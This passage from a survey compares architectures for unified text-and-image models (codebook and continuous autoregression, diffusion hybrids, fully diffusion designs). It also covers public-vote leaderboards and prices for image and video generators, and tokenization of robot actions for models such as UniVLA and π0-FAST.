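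LongCat-Next represents each position in an image with eight codes, one per level. Each level has 16,384 entries, so a position carries 8 × 14 = 112 bits, compared with 17 for a token in Emu3.5. The main network takes only one step per position, and a small extra transformer works out the eight codes.

Meituan's team tested whether this rounding harms understanding by giving a smaller language model the same kind of image features with and without the rounding.

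| Test | Continuous, short training | Discrete, short training | Continuous, long training | Discrete, long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (out of 1,000) | 776 | 720 | 858 | 844 |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 88.9 | 86.7 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| ChartQA | 80.6 | 76.8 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| MMMU | 49.1 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 |

Discrete tokens were clearly worse in the short runs, which used 9 billion tokens, but most of the difference disappeared in the long runs, which used 305 billion. The result answers one common objection to Emu3's approach, at least for understanding and for tokens this rich. It doesn't show that the same tokens are equally good for generating images.

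At full scale, LongCat-Next scored 70.6 on MMMU, more than twice Emu3's 31.6. Meituan's team says it outperforms Qwen3-VL-A3B, a specialised understanding model with a similar number of active parameters, but its lead in the published table is narrow, with 11 wins and 10 losses. In image generation, it scored higher than FLUX.1-dev and lower than Qwen-Image on all seven benchmarks in the comparison.

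LongCat-Next also uses flow matching, in a small network that sharpens image textures. The team added it because the ordinary decoder gets the layout and objects right but leaves the picture too smooth. A similar network improves the sound.

### One vector at a time, without a codebook

StepFun, another Chinese developer, built NextStep-1 (August 2025) on the language model Qwen2.5-14B. Like Emu3, it generates an image patch by patch in order, but each patch is a vector of 64 numbers instead of a code from a codebook. After the transformer has processed the sequence so far, a separate network generates the next vector from noise by flow matching, as in the masked autoregressive design of Li and colleagues. This network has 157 million parameters, about 1% as many as the transformer.

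StepFun's team, in *NextStep-1* (2025), describes this as a way between two unsatisfactory options. Earlier autoregressive generators either used a codebook, which loses detail, or handed the picture to a large diffusion model, which needs a lot of computation. Continuous vectors have their own difficulty, because training tends to become unstable as they get longer. The team's remedy was to normalise the vectors and add a random amount of noise to them while training the tokenizer:

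noisy vector = normalised vector + α · noise, with α drawn at random between 0 and a fixed maximum

The tokenizer's decoder thus learns to produce a good picture from slightly wrong vectors, like those the model generates.

NextStep-1 scored 85.28 on DPG-Bench and 0.63 on GenEval, or 0.73 when it first wrote out its reasoning about the prompt. On the English version of OneIG-Bench it scored 0.417, compared with 0.311 for Emu3 and 0.564 for Emu3.5, which came out two months later and uses a codebook. Better results therefore didn't require dropping the codebook, though Emu3.5 is more than twice as large as NextStep-1 and was trained on several times as much data.

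A second ByteDance group, Zhuang, Ai and colleagues (2026), came to the opposite conclusion about continuous vectors. In *UniWeTok*, they argue that generating these vectors one after another often leads to accumulating errors and repetitive output, and that discrete tokens are more robust. They also criticise Transfusion and Show-o for adding diffusion losses, which they say "breaks the autoregressive paradigm". Their tokenizer stores each 32×32 block of pixels as 128 yes-or-no values, which gives 2¹²⁸ possible codes.

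No network can assign a separate probability to each of 2¹²⁸ codes, so Zhuang and colleagues adopted an existing design, BitDance, which produces each token's 128 values by diffusion. Their model scored 86.63 on DPG-Bench, so the combination works, but a model that uses diffusion is odd evidence against diffusion losses. StepFun's continuous model and ByteDance's discrete one have much the same structure, with a transformer that proceeds token by token and a diffusion step that fills in each token.

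### Two losses in one transformer

BAGEL, which ByteDance released in May 2025, learns text by next-token prediction and images by flow matching, as Transfusion does. It starts from a Qwen2.5 language model and uses 7 billion of its 14 billion parameters for each token. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why they rejected the alternatives. Codebook prediction is easy to build with existing software, but they considered its images worse than those of diffusion models and its generation too slow. Attaching a separate diffusion model to a language model takes little compute to train and can score well. But they argue that the language model must then compress everything it knows about the conversation into a small number of vectors, which could lose information when the context is long.

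The complaint about quality was reasonable at the time, but Emu3.5 and NextFlow have since made it outdated. The complaint about the connection between the language model and the diffusion model is still a prediction, because it concerns long contexts with many pictures and passages of text, and the usual benchmarks use a single prompt.

Deng and colleagues also ran a controlled test of how many parameters the two tasks should share. Starting from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, they compared a single shared network, a version with a second copy of some layers for generating images, and a version with a second copy of all the trainable parameters. Each image token passes through only one copy, so the three versions need the same computation. The version with the full second copy had the lowest loss, with the largest advantage on image generation. BAGEL therefore has two complete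 sets of parameters that interact only through attention. Deng and colleagues conclude that the two tasks favor different parameter values, at least at this size, though part of the improvement could come from having twice as many parameters.

BAGEL also represents each image twice. It uses vectors from SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder, for understanding, and vectors from the autoencoder of FLUX, a family of diffusion models, for generation. Zhang and colleagues object that such a model must encode its own pictures again before it can discuss them. The extra computation is small, since one pass through an encoder takes little time compared with many denoising steps in a far larger network. The more serious objection is that training on generation may improve understanding less, and vice versa, if the two tasks use different representations of the same picture.

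BAGEL is good at both understanding and generation. It scores 55.3 on MMMU and 0.82 on GenEval, or 0.88 with rewritten prompts, which is higher than any autoregressive model in Zhang and colleagues' table. It scores lower than NextFlow on PRISM-Bench, 65.1 to 78.8, and is especially weak at rendering text.

### A language model that hands over to diffusion

Adding a diffusion model to an existing language model takes less work than training one network with two losses. According to *G²TR* (2026), a paper on making such models faster, InternVL-U's developers started with a strong image-understanding model and added a specialised diffusion component, to keep the original model's abilities while gaining good generation and editing. In Meituan's comparison, InternVL-U, with 4 billion parameters in total, scored 54.7 on MMMU and 85 on GenEval, about the same as BAGEL, which uses 7 billion parameters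 per token.

Alibaba's Qwen-Image makes only images, using a language model to process the prompt for a diffusion model. It has the highest overall PRISM-Bench score in Zhang and colleagues' table and scores 4.27 on ImgEdit, an image-editing benchmark, against BAGEL's 3.20. These results show no sign of harm from the narrow connection that Deng and colleagues worry about.

Alibaba's Qwen team also worked with Fudan University on UniAR (June 2026), which switches from autoregression to diffusion much later. In *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context*, Peng, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe an autoregressive model that predicts the whole image as discrete tokens before a diffusion model produces the pixels. The autoregressive model also uses these tokens as its input for understanding images, so it can discuss a picture it has just made without encoding it again.

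The tokenizer takes SigLIP 2 features from four layers of the encoder and stores them as strings of 64 bits. At each step, the transformer predicts a 2×2 group of positions, or 1,024 bits (4 positions × 4 layers × 64 bits). It has a separate output for each bit, so it doesn't have to choose from an enormous list of possible combinations. A 1,024×1,024 image takes 256 steps, compared with Emu3.5's 4,096, partly because the tokens describe the image at half that width and height and the decoder enlarges it. During training, Peng and colleagues flip some of the input bits at random so the model learns to continue from its own mistakes.

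UniAR's decoder started as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model that BAAI also used for Emu3.5's optional decoder. Peng and colleagues removed the decoder's access to the prompt. A decoder that receives the prompt could correct the autoregressive model's errors, for example by adding a missing object, which would make it hard to tell which part was responsible for the result. UniAR scored 0.85 on GenEval without rewritten prompts, and since its decoder never received the prompts, the autoregressive model must have chosen the objects, colours and positions. This is better evidence for BAAI's view than most, because it shows that autoregression can plan a picture well. However, UniAR's developers, who are from a leading AI company, still used diffusion to produce the pixels.

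### Diffusion for everything but text

FLUX 3 moves furthest from autoregression among the commercial systems. The German company Black Forest Labs announced it in July 2026 as one flow-matching model for images, video and audio. It produces up to 20 seconds of video with sound. The company opened it first to selected users.

*FLUX 3* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) makes an argument about data as much as method. It argues that images, video and sound are each an incomplete record of the same world, so a model should learn more from all of them together than from any one. For example, the sound of a collision has to match the impact, and an object's motion has to fit its weight. BAAI gives a similar reason for training one model on everything, so the case for joint training doesn't favour autoregression.

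FLUX 3 isn't a unified model in the sense used for Emu3, however. It takes language as a prompt, and the company lists images, video, sound and predicted actions as outputs, but not answers in text. FLUX 3 therefore supports the view that diffusion can cover several kinds of data at commercial quality, but doesn't show whether it can cover text, which BAAI's Huang Tiejun considers decisive. The company published neither the model's size nor a comparison with an autoregressive model trained on the same data. In its preliminary tests, evaluators preferred FLUX 3's videos to Seedance 2.0's in 52% of comparisons.

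### Diffusion for text as well

Research groups have built models that use diffusion for both text and images, though mostly small ones. In *FUDOKI*, Wang, Lai and colleagues from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei object to autoregression because it generates images row by row and because each token can use only the tokens before it, which they say restricts reasoning. Their model uses discrete flow, a relative of discrete diffusion that moves all the tokens from random values towards a finished text or image.

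Muddit, a discrete diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, shows how uneven such systems have been. In a comparison by Tao and colleagues, it scored 0.61 on GenEval, better than Emu3's 0.54 on the original prompts, and a respectable 68.2 on VQAv2. But it scored 13.0 on SEED-Bench, about half of what guessing would give, and 52.5 on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, where guessing gives about 50. A score below chance usually means that a model has failed to answer in the required form, so these results may reflect Muddit's fine-tuning more than its method, but it isn't yet a general replacement for an autoregressive model.

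MF-1 is the most complete attempt to do without both codebooks and next-token prediction. Tao and colleagues at Huazhong University of Science and Technology built it with the driving-technology company Horizon Robotics and others. It is the fully continuous model that beat both Transfusion's and Chameleon's designs in their matched comparison. It came to wider notice in November 2026 through *不做Token化，也不搞双系统！多模态模型有了第三条路* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, which presented it as a "third route" for multimodal models, with neither tokenised images nor two systems.

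MF-1 treats a document as a sequence of chunks. A chunk is either eight text tokens or a whole image. Pretrained encoders turn each text token into 512 numbers and each image into a 16×16 grid of vectors with 1,152 numbers each. If the chunks are c₁ to c_K, the model generates them in order:

p(document) = p(c₁) · p(c₂ | c₁) · … · p(c_K | c₁, …, c_K₋₁)

This applies the chain rule, as Emu3 does, but to chunks instead of tokens. There is no generation order within a chunk. The program starts with noise and turns it into text or image vectors through several steps of flow matching, in which the network uses all the earlier chunks and every position in the current one.

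At each step the network predicts the clean chunk and converts that prediction into a velocity:

v = (predicted clean chunk − current noisy chunk) / (1 − t)

A correct prediction gives the same velocity as in ordinary flow matching. Text and images use the same loss function, and only the order of the chunks changes with the task. A caption followed by an image trains generation, and an image followed by a caption trains understanding.

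To turn vectors into words, Tao and colleagues trained a separate six-layer decoder that receives a block of vectors and picks all eight tokens at once. They trained it with cross-entropy, so the last step still chooses from a fixed vocabulary, though the main network does not. "Neither two systems" also somewhat overstates how unified MF-1 is, because the model has separate encoders, decoders and internal layers for text and images, although it uses one loss and one way of generating for both.

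When MF-1 answers questions, it takes 16 steps to generate every eight tokens. That is two model calls per token, or four with guidance, whereas an ordinary language model needs one. Each of MF-1's calls also processes eight positions instead of one, so this design currently has no speed advantage over next-token prediction for text.

Joint pre-training helped. A model trained only on the final tasks, for the same total of 155 billion tokens, scored 0.53 on GenEval and 36.0 on MMBench, compared with 0.82 and 67.2 for the pre-trained version. The evidence on language is much weaker. Tao and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how predictable MF-1's text was. This tests fluency but not knowledge or reasoning, and can favor bland text. On OK-VQA, which asks questions about images that need outside knowledge, MF-1 scored 39.1, while the autoregressive Qwen-VL-Chat scored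 56.6 with over four times the parameters and about 20 times the training tokens. MF-1 can handle short captions and answers together with images using one continuous method, but it is unknown whether it could write a long report or a computer program.

### What the designs have in common

The table lists the main systems in the order of their families, from codebook prediction to diffusion for everything.

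| System | Release | What generates text | What generates images | Visual representation | Pretrained parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextFlow | January 2026 | Next-token prediction | Next-scale prediction, with an optional diffusion decoder | Discrete, two codebooks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SigLIP 2 |
| LongCat-Next | March 2026 | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction, then a decoder and a flow-matching refiner | Discrete, eight codes per position | Meituan's own language model, a vision encoder |
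| NextStep-1 | August 2025 | Next-token prediction | Autoregression, with flow matching for each patch | Continuous | Qwen2.5-14B, FLUX autoencoder |
| BAGEL | May 2025 | Next-token prediction | Flow matching in the same transformer | Continuous, one encoder for each task | Qwen2.5, SigLIP 2, FLUX autoencoder |
| InternVL-U | By March 2026 | Next-token prediction | A diffusion component | One encoder for each task | A model for understanding images |
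| Qwen-Image | 2025 | None (images only) | Diffusion, steered by a language model | Continuous | Qwen2.5-VL |
| UniAR | June 2026 | Next-token prediction | Autoregression, then a diffusion decoder | Discrete, strings of bits | Qwen3-8B, SigLIP 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
| FLUX 3 | July 2026 (early access) | None (images, video and audio) | Flow matching | Not published | Not published |
| Muddit | May 2025 | Discrete diffusion | Discrete diffusion | Discrete | No language model |
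| MF-1 | September 2026 | Flow matching in blocks of eight tokens | Flow matching | Continuous | T5-small, SigLIP 2, an image decoder |

Every system in the table with more than 2 billion parameters that writes text does so by next-token prediction. The larger developers thus agree with BAAI about text, but not about images. Apart from BAAI's own models, LongCat-Next comes closest to Emu3's method, but it still passes its images through a flow-matching network at the end.

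The most common arrangement is for autoregression to settle what the picture contains and for diffusion to supply at least some of the detail. Developers differ mainly over where one hands over to the other. In NextStep-1 it happens at every patch, in UniAR after all the tokens, and in NextFlow only if the user wants a sharper result. Hybrids have moved towards the same arrangement from the other side. *Representation Forcing for Bottleneck-Free Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) starts from BAGEL's architecture but has the model predict a sequence of discrete tokens that describe the image before it generates any pixels by flow matching. The training loss is the sum of all three parts:

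L = L_text + L_description + L_pixels

The first two terms are cross-entropy losses for next-token prediction, and the third is a flow-matching loss. UniAR splits the work similarly, but its pixel generator is a separate network.

Developers agree even more about how to represent images. NextFlow, BAGEL, UniAR and MF-1 belong to four different families, but all use the image-text encoder SigLIP 2. LongCat-Next uses an encoder trained on questions about images, Zhuang and colleagues trained their tokenizer to imitate such an encoder, and BAAI trained Emu3.5's tokenizer to reproduce SigLIP features. Tao and colleagues compared image representations in a small version of MF-1. SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, both gave better images and captions than autoencoders designed to reconstruct pixels. NextStep-1 is the main exception. Emu3's original tokenizer, trained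 only to reconstruct images and video, now seems to be the part of its design that other developers have most clearly abandoned, and replacing it didn't require giving up autoregression.

Several developers have also moved away from sharing every parameter between text and images. BAGEL has two full sets of parameters, Representation Forcing has separate layers for understanding, description and pixels, and UniAR has four extra layers used only for generating images. In MF-1, sharing the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) lowered the CIDEr caption score from 47.9 to 42.0, while sharing the attention layers did little harm. Meituan's team instead kept one pool of experts for all kinds of token, from which a router selects. This may produce some of the same separation without it being planned.

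### How much the choices prove

The agreement on next-token prediction for text and diffusion for image detail may partly reflect which parts were available, not just which designs were best. Most developers in the table started from existing language models, and at least five of the designs use a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A team that starts from an autoregressive language model has all but chosen autoregression for its text. Available parts also favored diffusion for images, since the FLUX autoencoder and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were free to download and already worked well.

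Budgets also affect which designs get tested. Zhang and colleagues trained NextFlow on 1,024 processors and 40 times as many tokens as MF-1's pre-training. A university group can't test an unusual design at that scale, and a company that can may not want to risk the money. Diffusion for text could be missing from the larger systems because it's worse, as Wang and colleagues' experiments on training compute suggest, or because few developers have paid for a serious attempt. Researchers also have a reason to prefer novel designs, since a small improvement on Transfusion is harder to publish than a third route.

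Large companies seem to be backing several methods while the question remains open, so a single release doesn't represent a company's settled opinion. ByteDance researchers produced BAGEL, NextFlow and UniWeTok within about nine months, and criticised one another's approaches in the three papers. Alibaba developed Qwen-Image and also contributed to UniAR.

The scores are difficult to compare because developers usually test their own models and copy the other results from earlier papers. BAAI reports 0.86 on GenEval for Emu3.5, while Meituan's team measured 0.73 when it ran the test itself. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scores 0.74 in Zhang and colleagues' table and 0.62 in Tao and colleagues'. Differences in prompts and settings can explain such gaps, but the gaps are larger than most of those between the leading systems. Benchmarks that developers design don't always favor their own models.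 On EditCanvas, Zhang and colleagues' test of image editing, NextFlow scored 8.04 and Emu3.5 scored 8.37, even though NextFlow had won on the two older editing tests.

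## User preference, speed and price in deployed image and video models

Developers' own tables are hard to compare, but two websites, Arena (formerly LMArena) and Artificial Analysis, rank image models by public vote. A user sees two pictures made from the same prompt, without knowing which models made them, and picks the better one. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes Artificial Analysis' version as head-to-head matches that the general public judges. These votes are good evidence of which products people prefer, but only indirect evidence about how autoregression compares with diffusion.

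### How votes become a rating

Both sites publish scores in the style of Elo ratings, which come from chess. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, Arena calculates its coding scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single score R. On the usual scale, the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program then finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If A wins 64 of its 100 matches against B, the best-fitting gap is 400 · log₁₀(64/36), or 100 points. If B in turn leads C by 100 points, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

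Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 fell from 1339 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* in June 2026 to 1171 around September. Most of that drop reflects a shift of the whole scale, but the model's lead over Google's Nano Banana 2 also narrowed, from 84 points to 47.

A new model's score can be quite inaccurate at first. In June, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 had just joined the leaderboard and was tied with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 at 1265. By September, the HiDream model was 85 points behind.

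### The leading image models

These were the top seven in Artificial Analysis' September ranking. The prices are for images of 1,024×1,024 pixels bought from the developer.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1195 | $210.70 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare (max) | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1189 | $210.70 |
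| GPT Image 2 (high) | OpenAI | April 2026 | 1171 | $211.00 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | August 2026 | 1153 | $60.00 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | August 2026 | 1148 | $38.90 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | February 2026 | 1124 | $67.00 |
| Muse Image | Meta | July 2026 | 1112 | $10.00 |

Each score has a margin of error of 8 to 11 points, so the two versions of GPT Image 2.5 are tied. Sunburst has a clear lead of 71 points over Google's Nano Banana 2, which means that voters should prefer Sunburst's picture about 60% of the time.

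OpenAI also led Arena's ranking on 3 June 2026, after 5.4 million votes (Arena, 2026). Its best model had 1384 points, followed by the best from Reve (1280), Google (1269) and Microsoft (1254). When GPT Image 2 came out that April, Arena had announced a record lead of 242 points over Google's best model, enough to win 80% of matches. By June, OpenAI's lead over Google was 115 points, which corresponds to winning 66% of matches.

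The ranking has kept changing since. In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that the company's new model ranked second. In the last week of November, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered in 11th place with 1296 points, the highest position of any Chinese model, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

OpenAI also led in image editing, though by a smaller margin. In April, GPT Image 2 scored 125 points higher on Arena than Google's best model for editing a single picture and 90 points higher for combining several.

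### What OpenAI and Google have said about their methods

OpenAI's success matters to BAAI's argument because the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025, built into its GPT-4o model, is autoregressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) says that DALL-E was a diffusion model, while the new generator is "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". It describes the new approach as significantly more capable than the earlier DALL-E 3 models.

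So a leading company replaced diffusion with autoregression in one of the most widely used AI products, about six months after BAAI released Emu3. This is the best market evidence for BAAI's modest claim that autoregression can compete. It is weaker evidence for Emu3's design, because the statement doesn't specify whether the model predicts codes from a codebook or continuous vectors, or what turns its predictions into pixels.

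A sample image in OpenAI's launch post shows a whiteboard with a proposal to model text, pixels and sound "with one big autoregressive transformer". The listed advantages include broad knowledge of the world, better text rendering and unified post-training, much like BAAI's own case. The proposal begins with "suppose" and appears only in a demonstration image, so it hints at the model's design but doesn't specify it.

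Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reported a common guess outside OpenAI that GPT-4o first generates a rough image patch by patch and then passes it to a diffusion model, which starts from that image instead of random noise. If the guess is right, the system is a hybrid, somewhat like UniAR, and "autoregressive" describes only its first stage.

The 2025 statement does not necessarily apply to every later OpenAI model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, describes better instruction-following, faster responses and more faithful use of reference photos. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's changelog and model page, covers the November version's editing tools, file formats and prices. Neither account mentions a generation method, so the method behind today's leading image products is best treated as undisclosed. OpenAI charges $30 per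 million tokens of image output for GPT Image 2.6, but this does not establish how the model generates images, because a company could count an image's patches and bill for them under any method.

Google described its older Imagen 3 as a latent diffusion model. Its newer image models, such as Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image), belong to the Gemini family, which links them to a language model. They may still generate images by diffusion, as Qwen-Image does even though it also relies on a language model.

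### Votes for models with known methods

The methods behind many models further down Artificial Analysis' ranking are public. GPT Image 1 is the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI sold to other developers.

| Model | Released | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [flex] | November 2025 | Diffusion | 1027 |
| GPT Image 1 (high) | April 2025 | Autoregression, according to OpenAI | 1010 |
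| FLUX.1 Kontext [max] | May 2025 | Diffusion | 934 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Diffusion, steered by a language model | 888 |
| Infinity 8B | February 2025 | Autoregression, from coarse to fine | 874 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | Diffusion | 841 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | Diffusion | 839 |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | Diffusion | 776 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Diffusion | 677 |
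| Janus-Pro | January 2025 | Autoregression, token by token | 532 |

Two of the autoregressive models, Janus-Pro and Infinity, came out a month apart, but Infinity scores 342 points higher, enough to win 88% of their matches. Infinity also scores 33 points above FLUX.1 [dev], a popular open diffusion model, while Janus-Pro scores below every diffusion model in the table. With a gap this wide between two models of the same broad type, it is hard to attribute either result to autoregression.

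OpenAI's switch from diffusion to autoregression allows a comparison within one company, but most of OpenAI's gain in score is about what a developer might have expected from better data, larger models and more post-training, without changing method. GPT Image 1 scores 234 points more than DALL-E 3, which would give it 79% of the votes between the two. It came out 19 months later, so the gain was about 12 points a month. Stability AI used diffusion throughout and gained 162 points in the 15 months from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, or about 11 a month.

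Settings also affect the scores. Artificial Analysis lists Pruna AI's P-Image-Ideogram at five quality levels, and its score rises from 916 at the lowest level to 997 at the second highest. Features outside the model can also help. Google's second-placed entry in Arena's April ranking could search the web, which may help with prompts about real people, places or events.

Prompt rewriting is another such feature, and it complicates the comparison between DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o in particular. According to Interconnects, a separate model used to rewrite users' prompts before the image generator received them, and this could produce an elephant when the user had asked for no elephants. GPT-4o uses one model to process the conversation and create the core of the image, and users may well have preferred its images for this reason. That would support BAAI's case for a unified model, but not for autoregression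 in particular, since Transfusion and BAGEL are unified in the same way and use diffusion for images.

Neither Emu3 nor Emu3.5 appears among the 165 entries in Artificial Analysis' ranking, and BAAI's benchmark results are a poor substitute for votes. In BAAI's table for the English OneIG-Bench, Qwen-Image scored slightly higher than GPT Image 1, but Artificial Analysis' voters put GPT Image 1 ahead of Qwen-Image by 122 points, which corresponds to winning about two matches in three. We therefore can't infer where voters would place Emu3.5 from its benchmark lead over both models.

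### Video

Video rankings have changed even faster. IT之家 reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video ranking in the top three in early September 2026. By mid-November it was eighth, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 (sixth) and 2.5 (seventh), according to IT之家's summary for that week.

Most well-known video generators whose developers have described their methods use diffusion. OpenAI described Sora, its 2024 video model, as a diffusion model, and Google said that Veo 3 uses latent diffusion. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 also uses diffusion, and FLUX 3 uses a form of it called flow matching. This doesn't prove that Wan 3.0 or Seedance 2.5 uses diffusion, since developers can change their methods between versions.

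FLUX 3 gives a rough idea of how a current video model whose method is known compares with the leaders. Its 52% preference rate over Seedance 2.0 in Black Forest Labs' own tests corresponds to a lead of about 14 Elo points, which may not be distinguishable from a tie. If Arena's voters had the same preference, FLUX 3 would rank around sixth there.

For images, BAAI can point to GPT-4o as a successful product that its developer calls autoregressive. It has no similar example among the video systems covered here whose methods are known. A plausible reason is the number of tokens that video requires, as it was for Emu3.5's diffusion video decoder. But commercial video generators also differ in their data and budgets, so their success with diffusion doesn't show that autoregression would have failed with the same resources.

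### Price and speed

Autoregressive image models can cost more or less than diffusion models. On Artificial Analysis' list, the autoregressive GPT Image 1 costs $167 per 1,000 images, while FLUX.1 Kontext [max], released a month later, costs $80 and FLUX.2 [flex] costs $60. But Infinity, whose coarse-to-fine autoregression takes far fewer calls than Emu3's method, costs $1.70, compared with $25 for FLUX.1 [dev].

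Prices also depend on what a company thinks customers will pay. OpenAI charges the same for Flare and Sunburst, although it offers Flare as the faster one. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared the two products on four tasks, from simple generation to combining several reference images. Neither did best on all four, but one cost twice as much as the other. On Artificial Analysis' list, with GPT Image 2.5 at its maximum setting, the price difference is about threefold.

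Diffusion models have become cheaper with little loss in voter preference. FLUX.2 [dev] scores 1000 and costs $12 per 1,000 images. The hosting company fal sells two faster versions, Turbo at $8 with a score of 998 and Flash at $5 with a score of 984. Given these scores, voters should prefer the original to Flash only 52% of the time, though it costs more than twice as much. To have a cost advantage, autoregressive models therefore have to be cheaper than these faster versions, not just standard diffusion models that take dozens of steps.

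OpenAI has made its products faster too. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 With Sketch* (2026) reported up to 50% lower latency for the September release, and gen-ai.news' *OpenAI Launches GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst* (2026) reported that the November version of Flare takes as little as six seconds per image. That is much faster than Emu3.5's token-by-token generation, but NextFlow's coarse-to-fine autoregression and Emu3.5's DiDA both come close to that speed. OpenAI can also spread the work over more or faster processors than a research group would use, so a six-second wait is compatible with either autoregression or diffusion.

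## Robot control and world prediction as tests of a single method

Huang Tiejun says that next-token prediction can handle any kind of data, including robot actions, so image and video products test only part of BAAI's claim. Actions are a demanding test because, although they are continuous numbers like pixels, a robot needs them on time, and a small error can make it knock over a cup.

### How a movement becomes tokens

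A typical robot arm takes seven numbers per command: three for the position of its hand, three for the hand's rotation and one for the gripper. The simplest way to turn these numbers into tokens is to divide each one's range into 256 bins and use the bin's index as the token. At 20 commands a second, one second of movement takes 7 × 20 = 140 tokens. A two-armed robot that takes 14 numbers per command and 50 commands a second needs 700.

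Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, found that binning works badly at high command rates, and long sequences are only part of the reason. Movement is smooth, so each command nearly repeats the one before, and a model can get a low next-token loss by copying that one. When they sampled the same synthetic curve more and more finely, the model's predictions got worse, until it repeated the first value.

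Their tokenizer, FAST, therefore compresses the movement first, much as JPEG compresses a photograph. It takes H successive values of one number, a₀ to a_(H−1), and calculates how much of each frequency k they contain:

C_k = s_k · ∑ aₙ · cos(πk(2n + 1) / 2H), with s₀ = √(1/H) and s_k = √(2/H) for the other frequencies

FAST then multiplies the results by 10 and rounds them. If the four values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02, which become 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, close to the original values even though half the stored numbers are zero. FAST then merges common runs of numbers into single tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024, as language models do with common letter combinations. The two-armed robot now needs 53 tokens on average instead of 700. The low frequencies come first, so the model generates the overall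 movement before its details, as next-scale prediction does for images.

### Emu3 as a robot controller

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*, used FAST to turn Emu3 into a robot controller called UniVLA. The team included BAAI researchers. They kept Emu3's transformer and image tokenizer and gave the last 1,024 text entries in the vocabulary to actions. A sequence starts with the instruction and then alternates between what the cameras show and what the robot does:

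instruction, image₁, action₁, image₂, action₂, …

Training had two stages after Emu3's pre-training on text and images. In the first, the model learned to predict the next images in 622,000 robot videos, with no action labels. In the second, it learned to predict actions, with the loss computed only on the action tokens.

The main test was CALVIN, a simulation that Mees, Hermann and colleagues described in *CALVIN* (2021). A robot arm stands at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three coloured blocks. It has to carry out five instructions in a row, drawn from 34 tasks such as opening the drawer or stacking blocks. The desk has four versions, A to D, which differ in their textures and in the positions of the door, button and switch. According to *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025), the test uses 1,000 of these five-instruction sequences,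 and the score is the average number of tasks completed out of five.

After training on all four desks, UniVLA scored 4.63 on desk D and completed all five tasks in 85.1% of the chains. After training only on desks A, B and C, it scored 4.41 and completed all five in 75.1%. The best earlier models in Wang and colleagues' table scored 4.49 and 4.28 under the same two conditions, so the results support Huang's statement that the general approach matches models designed for robots.

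The margin is less clear on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks. UniVLA's average success rate was 95.5%, which Wang and colleagues present as a record. But their table omits OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions in parallel. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists four scores for OpenVLA-OFT that average 97.1%.

The method also extends to driving. On the NAVSIM benchmark, UniVLA scored 81.7 with only a front camera and without pre-training on driving videos. The best specialised system in the comparison scored 84.0 using several cameras and a laser scanner.

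These benchmarks don't test whether the model is fast enough to control a real arm, because the simulator can pause while the model computes. CALVIN's arm takes 30 commands a second and UniVLA plans ten at a time, so a real arm would need a new plan every third of a second.

### Tokens and flow matching on the same robots

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has compared the two methods more directly than anyone has for images, because it built both into the same model. Its π0 combines a language model that accepts images with a 300-million-parameter network, the action expert, which produces one second of movement by flow matching. Pertsch and colleagues, mostly from the company, made a version called π0-FAST that predicts action tokens instead.

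After training on about 10,000 hours of robot data, π0-FAST did as well as π0 on tasks such as folding laundry and needed only a fifth of the GPU time for training. But π0-FAST took about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of movement, compared with 100 for π0, because it generates 30 to 60 tokens with a language model of 2 billion parameters. π0 takes ten denoising steps with a much smaller network. Both plans can contain 50 commands per second, so π0-FAST can still move smoothly, but it can't revise its plan as often and reacts late if a cup slips.

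Driess and colleagues then combined the two methods. They suspected that π0 learned slowly because its action expert starts with random parameters, and the expert's early errors disrupt what the language model already knows. In their version, the language model learns from text and FAST tokens while the expert learns by flow matching:

L = L_tokens + L_flow

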